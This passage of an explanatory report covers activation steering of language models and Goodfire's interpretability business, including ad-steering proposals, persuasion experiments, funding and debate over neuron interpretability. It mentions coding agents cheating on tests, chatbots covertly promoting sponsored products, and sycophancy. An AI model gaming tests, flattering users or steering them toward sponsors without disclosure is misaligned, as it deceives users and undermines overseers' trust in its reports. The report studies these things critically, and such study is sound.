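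Sliders may also interfere with one another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined pairs of persona vectors and found destructive interference only when both traits were easy to steer. Traits the model showed by default acted as anchors. The paper concludes that a slider is a poor metaphor for steering, and that developers need something more like a map of which traits a model expresses, hides or resists.

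A company could also vary a chatbot's warmth over time. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried to create a "distant crush", a character who is sometimes affectionate and sometimes guarded. They wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies, found a neuron in Qwen3.5-4B whose activity differed between the two kinds, and raised or lowered that neuron's activity between messages on a schedule.

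Three language models rated the replies and judged that the character had moved in the intended direction in 18–21 of 24 planned mood changes, compared with 7–9 when the researchers steered a random neuron. Steering worked mainly toward distance, because the character was already so eager that steering it toward warmth made little difference. Steering it toward distance also made it less useful. When asked to multiply 9 by 6, it sometimes replied "Who cares about math". Unpredictable affection might keep some users coming back, but Chawla and Dhiman didn't test that.

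Human judgments of steered text are more informative than a model's, but they don't measure persuasion. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward empathy and better bargaining. Human raters gave its single empathetic replies an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the unsteered model and 2.20 for a prompted one. In longer conversations, the differences weren't statistically significant. The bargaining partner was another language model, so the experiment can't show whether a steered seller would get a better price from a person.

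Developers could often use a model in place of human raters, but not always. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings that 190 people gave to answers steered toward different emotions. Human and automated ratings of quality had a fairly high average correlation of 0.776, but the correlation ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. A company that relied on automated ratings could badly misjudge the quality of answers steered toward some emotions.

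### Steering toward products

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, propose a market in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. The platform chooses a strength for each advertiser that maximizes the total value to the advertisers and the user. It then charges each advertiser for the value that its influence takes away from everyone else:

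payment = others' best total without the advertiser − others' total with it

Suppose restaurants A and B both advertise, and the best mix is worth 60 to A and 72 to the user. Without B, the best mix would be worth 80 to A and 75 to the user. B then pays the difference, (80 + 75) − (60 + 72) = 23. This payment rule is meant to discourage advertisers from exaggerating how much they value a mention.

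The main experiments used prompts to set each advertiser's strength, but Liu and colleagues suggest that advertisers could instead pay to turn up SAE features, such as "luxury" or a feature for their own company. To illustrate this, they steered Gemma 2 9B with features for ice cream and lemon while asking it to plan a movie night for eight guests. They tried each feature at several strengths, up to the highest activation observed. The products became more prominent as the strengths rose, but very high strengths made the answers worse.

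This demonstration resembles Golden Gate Claude, except that it steers toward groceries instead of a bridge. It covers one request with one random seed, and nobody tested whether the answers increased ice cream sales. Steering toward ice cream in general is also easier than steering toward a particular brand, because the SAE may have no clear feature for a small advertiser.

The proposal counts the user's satisfaction, which gives the platform a reason to avoid pushy answers. In the experiments, however, language models estimated that satisfaction, and a real platform could give it less weight. Under this system, a prompted model still answered a request for a healthy lunch by promoting a fast-food restaurant's "protein-packed salads".

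*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the probabilities of the next token instead of the model's activations. Once the model has begun to write an advertised name, the system multiplies the probability of each token that would continue the name by exp(b), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With b = 2, this raises a token's probability from 10% to about 45%. A small network that takes the model's last-layer activation as input is used to set b and determine when to stop.

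Lin and colleagues report that this method scored 14.1% higher on average than the strongest competing methods on a benchmark for advertising in chatbots. The method could suit advertisers better than feature steering because it targets exact names. But the benchmark doesn't measure purchases, so it can't show how much the method would earn.

### What steering adds to a persuasive prompt

Companies can build a persuasive chatbot without steering. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models shifted people's views on UK policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with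 an unrelated chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

The effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those the team contacted again 5–10 months later. The team detected no effect when people had another chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first.

The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they gave more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Emphatic language didn't explain the models' advantage, so steering a model to sound more confident or emotional might do little to make it more persuasive, while a prompt can ask for more facts. When Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, its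 "persuasive" setting left Llama 3.1 8B with 61.4% accuracy on exam questions, but they didn't test whether the setting persuaded anyone.

Prompts can sell products too. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalog as sponsored:

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
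|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with a prompt to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with a prompt to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The chatbot was good at changing which book people chose, but it didn't make them want a book more. When people could swap their choice for $1, those who had used a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to keep the book than anyone else.

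The case for steering therefore depends on what it adds to a prompt. One possible advantage is finer control, which Goodfire also claimed. Kirk and colleagues found that each full step in steering strength raised Llama's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale. Equivalent steps in a prompt raised the score by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. A larger change per step doesn't necessarily mean finer control, and the comparison involves different models. But the steered model kept most of its performance on standard tests at strengths between -1 and 1.

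Steering is also harder for the user to override. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation, for example by saying "act more like a tool". The prompted models' scores shifted by about 4 points out of 10, while the strongly steered model's shifted by less than 0.25. This is useful in an experiment, where every participant has to receive the intended level of steering, but in a product, someone who finds a companion too intimate could ask it to back off and see little change.

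Lower cost is a weaker argument for steering. At Ember's later price for the 70B model, a 200-token instruction would add about $0.38 per thousand requests. Steering avoids this charge, but the company has to find or train a vector first and usually can't use the leading closed models.

Secrecy may matter more. Liu and colleagues point out that users can't extract an advertiser's instructions from a prompt if the influence comes from SAE features, and they acknowledge that ordinary people can understand a prompt more easily. This makes little difference to most users, since they never see the system prompt. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias. It matters more to an investigator or a whistleblower, because a leaked prompt with instructions to promote certain books is easy to understand,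 while a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers.

Companies have an incentive to tune their models for persuasion and engagement. Salvi and colleagues note that major ones are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, but that isn't evidence that they use steering. Researchers have shown that steering can increase attachment, but these sources don't document any company using it to increase engagement or sales. An outsider who saw only the replies would struggle to tell whether a prompt, training or a steering vector had produced them.

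## Do commercial incentives change what interpretability researchers study?

Commercial incentives have probably changed which uses of interpretability Goodfire's researchers pursue, and clearly affect who can use the company's tools. These incentives are a weaker explanation for the wider move from explaining models to working on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move in 2025 after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although it had no steering product to sell.

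### What investors paid for

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first round, which raised $7 million in August 2024, according to Contrary Research. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, and Anthropic was among the other investors. Goodfire's CEO said in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a mid-2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that he thought Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was its first in any company.

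B Capital led a $150 million round in February 2026 that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. (SVDaily's headline gives $125 million, but its article and Booth in TIME both give $150 million.) ITHome reported in November that OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which is more than four times that valuation.

Investors who pay this much expect a large business. Suppose they valued Goodfire at ten times the annual revenue they hoped for, or $125 million a year. The table shows how much of each product Goodfire would have to sell:

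| Product | Price | Sales for $125 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, 70B model | $1.90 per million tokens | About 66 trillion tokens |
| Silico | $12,000 per seat per year | About 10,400 seats |
| Research project | $1 million | 125 projects |

An Ember customer who used the larger model at the rate limit all year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 2,500 such customers. The tenfold multiple is an assumption, but at almost any multiple, a company with this valuation has reason to prefer large contracts with AI developers and drug companies to small payments from people experimenting with Llama.

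Goodfire's plans changed in that direction between the two larger funding rounds. In April 2025, according to SVDaily, it intended to spend the money on research and on Ember, its "flagship" platform. In February 2026, the month it deprecated Ember's API, it planned to expand its partnerships in life sciences and AI agents.

### Why start a company?

Eric Ho, now Goodfire's CEO, made the case for safety companies in a December 2023 forum post, before he founded one. He wrote that a company with venture capital can grow much faster than a nonprofit because donors' generosity doesn't limit it, and that it can recruit from a different pool of talent. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. He argued that a startup could begin with the short-term safety problems those businesses pay to solve, then use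 its position to work on long-term risks.

Goodfire raised its $207 million within 20 months of its founding, which supports the claim about speed. It is harder to establish whether the money goes to long-term risks, and Ho recognized this difficulty. He wrote that a founder who hopes to do safety research within an ordinary AI business has to find a business whose success truly depends on that research. He also recommended incorporating as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public goal as well as profit. Goodfire has a public benefit charter, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

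The forum post *should you start a for profit ai safety org* advises founders to try a nonprofit first, arguing that for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Nonprofits have to please their donors, but donors usually want to improve the world too, whereas customers mostly want to solve their own problems.

By contrast, *ai safety needs startups* finds too few examples of safety startups drifting from their safety mission to call it a pattern. Its strongest example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now accelerates frontier AI development. However, Anthropic has also used its influence to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because most companies of this kind are still young.

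In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. For instance, a bank that must explain why it rejected a mortgage application might pay more for a model whose reasons it can check. Amodei added that competitors who didn't like this should invest more in interpretability too.

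Ho's argument works even if customers don't care about explanations, as long as their money pays for research, while Amodei's requires customers to want explanations. If Amodei is right, selling interpretability could encourage researchers to explain models better. But the bank needs the reasons for only one decision, and a researcher could provide those without working out how the whole network operates.

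### From explanation to practical tasks

Goodfire began by selling access to features in Llama, but it now puts more emphasis on monitoring, training and scientific models. Some of the scientific work started early. Contrary Research dates the announcement of the Arc Institute partnership to February 2025, two months after Ember's launch. Goodfire also partnered with Radical AI, a materials science organization, that August.

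Goodfire has both scientific and commercial reasons to study biology. Ho told Sequoia Capital that the company likes to study "narrowly superhuman" models because they can teach people things nobody knows yet. Contrary Research points out that the same methods could help drug companies, which are likely to have much larger budgets than hobbyists. Either reason could explain Goodfire's choice of biology, so the choice isn't good evidence of a commercial motive.

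Basic research has also continued. Goodfire has published a series of papers on the shapes that concepts form inside language models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, its researchers found spatial representations of the periodic table and the tree of life and are using this work to improve steering. Another group at the company, under Lee Sharkey, studies a model's weights instead of its activations. Ho said in mid-2025 that most methods already in use worked with activations, so this group was not just improving an existing product.

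Comparison with Google DeepMind helps distinguish the effects of commercial pressure from those of disappointing results. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The tests included kinds of prompts missing from the training data, where SAEs might have been expected to help. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

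That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It now measured progress on concrete test tasks. DeepMind sold no steering service, so the need to sell one can't explain the shift.

The comparison has limits because Google sells AI models, and a research team there may also feel pressure to be useful to the rest of the company. University researchers are further from the market, but AxBench, largely the work of a group at Stanford, also found in early 2025 that SAE steering performed poorly. Even Goodfire's staff discussed why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, in a February 2026 podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

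The timing also suggests having a product can delay a change of direction. Goodfire kept offering SAE steering for 11 months after DeepMind's team had lowered its priority. The company had some reason to persist, because SAE probes had beaten ordinary ones on Rakuten's real messages. But a company with customers, documentation and a "flagship" platform also has more to lose by admitting a method is disappointing.

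Researchers also had reasons besides money to look for practical uses. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from skepticism to dismissal. A method that catches cheating or improves a medical model is a good answer to a skeptic, even if nobody pays for it.

Researchers' interests may also shape the companies they start. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 and set out to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company, according to Contrary Research. He wanted practical results before Goodfire had any customers. If a study found more practical work at companies than at universities, the difference could partly reflect people like him, who chose a company because they already wanted to do that work.

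Companies can still shape the field as they grow. Goodfire has hired Sharkey, who led early work on SAEs for language models, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start the modern field at OpenAI. Potts wrote his paper for an August 2025 meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Goodfire and Anthropic, which had already invested in Goodfire, organized the meeting for researchers from industry and universities. Inviting academics exposes companies to outside criticism, but it also gives the organizers a say in which questions get discussed.

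Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has denied online rumors that the company has hidden research agendas, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Outsiders can't check his denial, but commercial incentives can affect research without a secret agenda. Goodfire openly states that it wants to sell tools for designing models, and its research on training supports that goal.

### Who can use the tools

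Booth reports that Goodfire publishes its research freely but rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Ho sees the two practices as compatible, telling TIME that "the more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform." A company that sells tools to researchers has a reason to publish, because papers attract users.

In a 2023 forum post, Ho described interpretability software that people would download, probably with open source code, while companies paid for security, support and services. Ember instead ran on Goodfire's servers, so researchers depended on Goodfire to keep it running.

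That matters now that Goodfire has deprecated the API. Once the service is off, nobody can use it to repeat the experiments that relied on it. These include Berg and colleagues' study of what models report about their own experience, and Sprejer and colleagues' test of Auto Steer. Someone who wanted to reproduce a study without Ember would need several things:

| What the researcher needs | Available without Ember? |
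|---|---|
| The Llama model | Yes |
| The SAE | Yes, Goodfire released it |
| The features and values used in the study | Only if the original researchers saved them |
| The way Ember applied each value | Would have to be reconstructed |
| Auto Steer | No |

The fourth item is easy to overlook. In simplified form, Ember changed an activation like this:

h′ = h + k × a × d

Here d is the feature's direction from the SAE, and a is the value the developer chose, such as 0.6. Ember used the constant k to convert that value into a push of a particular size. A researcher could try different values of k until the new answers resembled the old ones. But if the results still differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original study or the estimate of k was wrong.

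Anthropic's research has a similar problem. Outsiders can't rerun Golden Gate Claude because Anthropic hasn't released the model or its SAE. Louapre had to try the idea on a Llama model much smaller than the one he wanted to understand, but others can check the result he published.

Researchers with enough computing power can run released SAEs themselves instead of using hosted tools. Neuronpedia lists Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B alongside releases from OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University and individual researchers, including SAEs for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A study that uses one of these SAEs and reports the layer, feature and steering strength doesn't depend on any company staying in the same business.

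Cost is another barrier, since few students could pay $1,000 a month for Silico. The Cognitive Revolution says Goodfire will soon offer special prices and grants to safety researchers. That would help, but Goodfire would decide who receives the grants, including whether to fund people who want to test its claims.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On October 15, 2026, Goodfire published an essay in which Cammarata argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* explains that he presented this as an ambitious hypothesis supported by experiments, not as definitive proof. The essay is a useful test of whether a company with something to sell exaggerates its findings.

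Cammarata disputes superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One of its best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

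He thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings developed through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern and then adds related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

At OpenAI in 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% of them have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His 90% figure comes from Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, so thezvi warns against treating the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

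The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more than the sample size, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

A broad enough description can make almost any list seem coherent. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then suggests that all of them are made in Italy. He uses this to show how a network might organize concepts differently from people. But someone who looks hard enough for something the examples have in common may find a property that the network doesn't use. A stricter test would have people or models predict, from the description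 alone, which new examples activate the neuron. Repeating the test with descriptions written for random collections of examples would show how often the method finds a pattern that isn't there.

Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time would be enough. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

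Others were far more enthusiastic. Ball, whom thezvi lists as working at OpenAI, wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Evžen Wybitul observed that much of the praise in his feed came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was merely fine. In a longer article, Ball was more cautious than in his first reaction and acknowledged that Cammarata may well be wrong.

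Goodfire sells tools for reading models, so it benefits if people believe models are readable. It also published the essay before the technical paper that is supposed to support it, so readers saw the conclusion before they could check the methods. If OpenAI was considering buying Goodfire around that time, OpenAI's employees weren't the most neutral judges, although nothing suggests that roon or Ball knew of any talks.

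Other evidence suggests that the essay isn't a sales pitch. Cammarata helped develop the theory he now rejects, and he calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. The essay also undermines the reasoning behind Ember. In mid-2025, Ho told Sequoia Capital that superposition "was real" and that SAEs could untangle it. But by the time Goodfire published the opposite view, it no longer had an SAE steering service to protect.

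The claim also has some independent support. Nine months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from an SAE. A researcher may therefore be able to trace how a model produced an answer through about as few neurons as SAE features, although those neurons could still be hard to interpret. Arora and Wu also led the AxBench study, so they had already published results that were inconvenient for companies selling SAEs.

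Goodfire's marketing is clearer evidence of exaggeration. Its April 2025 funding announcement said that Ember let users "precisely shape" a model's behavior. Within months, Ho told Sequoia Capital that the company hadn't "quite cracked" making precise edits that create a useful model without unintended side effects. He also predicted that researchers would fully understand neural networks in 2028.

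Several outlets that cover Goodfire have interests of their own. TIME received the November paper before publication and disclosed that Goodfire's investors include Salesforce, whose CEO, Marc Benioff, owns the magazine. The Cognitive Revolution's host intends to apply for one of Goodfire's planned grants. Sequoia Capital and the firm behind Contrary Research invest in startups. These interests don't make the outlets' facts wrong, and TIME quoted an outside researcher on the method's limits, but critics such as Nanda deserve more weight on technical questions. Nanda also has an interest, since he works for a competitor in AI research.

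### Do customers pay for safety?

Customers pay for safety when a failure would hurt them, because a safer model is then also a better product. Rakuten had an obvious reason to keep its users' personal data away from other companies, and a business that runs coding agents wants programs that work instead of ones that cheat on tests.

The incentive is weaker when someone else would bear most of the harm. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and prevents an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The accident would cost the company $20 million and other people $980 million. The company's expected saving is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the monitor. For society as a whole, the expected saving is $10 million, ten times the price.

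Laws can close this gap by making the company liable for more of the harm or requiring it to use a monitor. In a 2023 post, Ho anticipated that regulators might eventually require companies to explain what their models do. Without such rules, a vendor will find it easier to sell protection against common, expensive faults than against rare disasters.

Commercial and safety goals can overlap. Ho expected most of what companies monitored to be mundane, but thought the same systems might give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Similarly, an AI developer could buy Fel and colleagues' method for reducing cheating to get a more reliable coding agent and also end up with a safer one. McGrath told TIME that the method could become one of the biggest advances in alignment technology if Goodfire can scale it up and overcome the problems with monitoring.

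Sycophancy shows how safety and sales can conflict. When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked why OpenAI had found it hard to make ChatGPT less flattering, Ho answered that flattery is part of what users want. A company that expects to lose users by making its chatbot more honest may not pay for the change, even if Goodfire can make it.

Goodfire could use income from ordinary customers to pay for safety work that nobody would buy, and its planned discounts for safety researchers are a modest step toward this. Balsam has also signed an open letter on pacing the development of frontier AI, although slower development could mean less work for a company that sells to AI developers. The public evidence so far consists mainly of investment, prices and plans. It doesn't show how much of the $207 million has gone to reducing severe risks, or how much Goodfire would keep spending on that work if investors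 wanted a quicker return.
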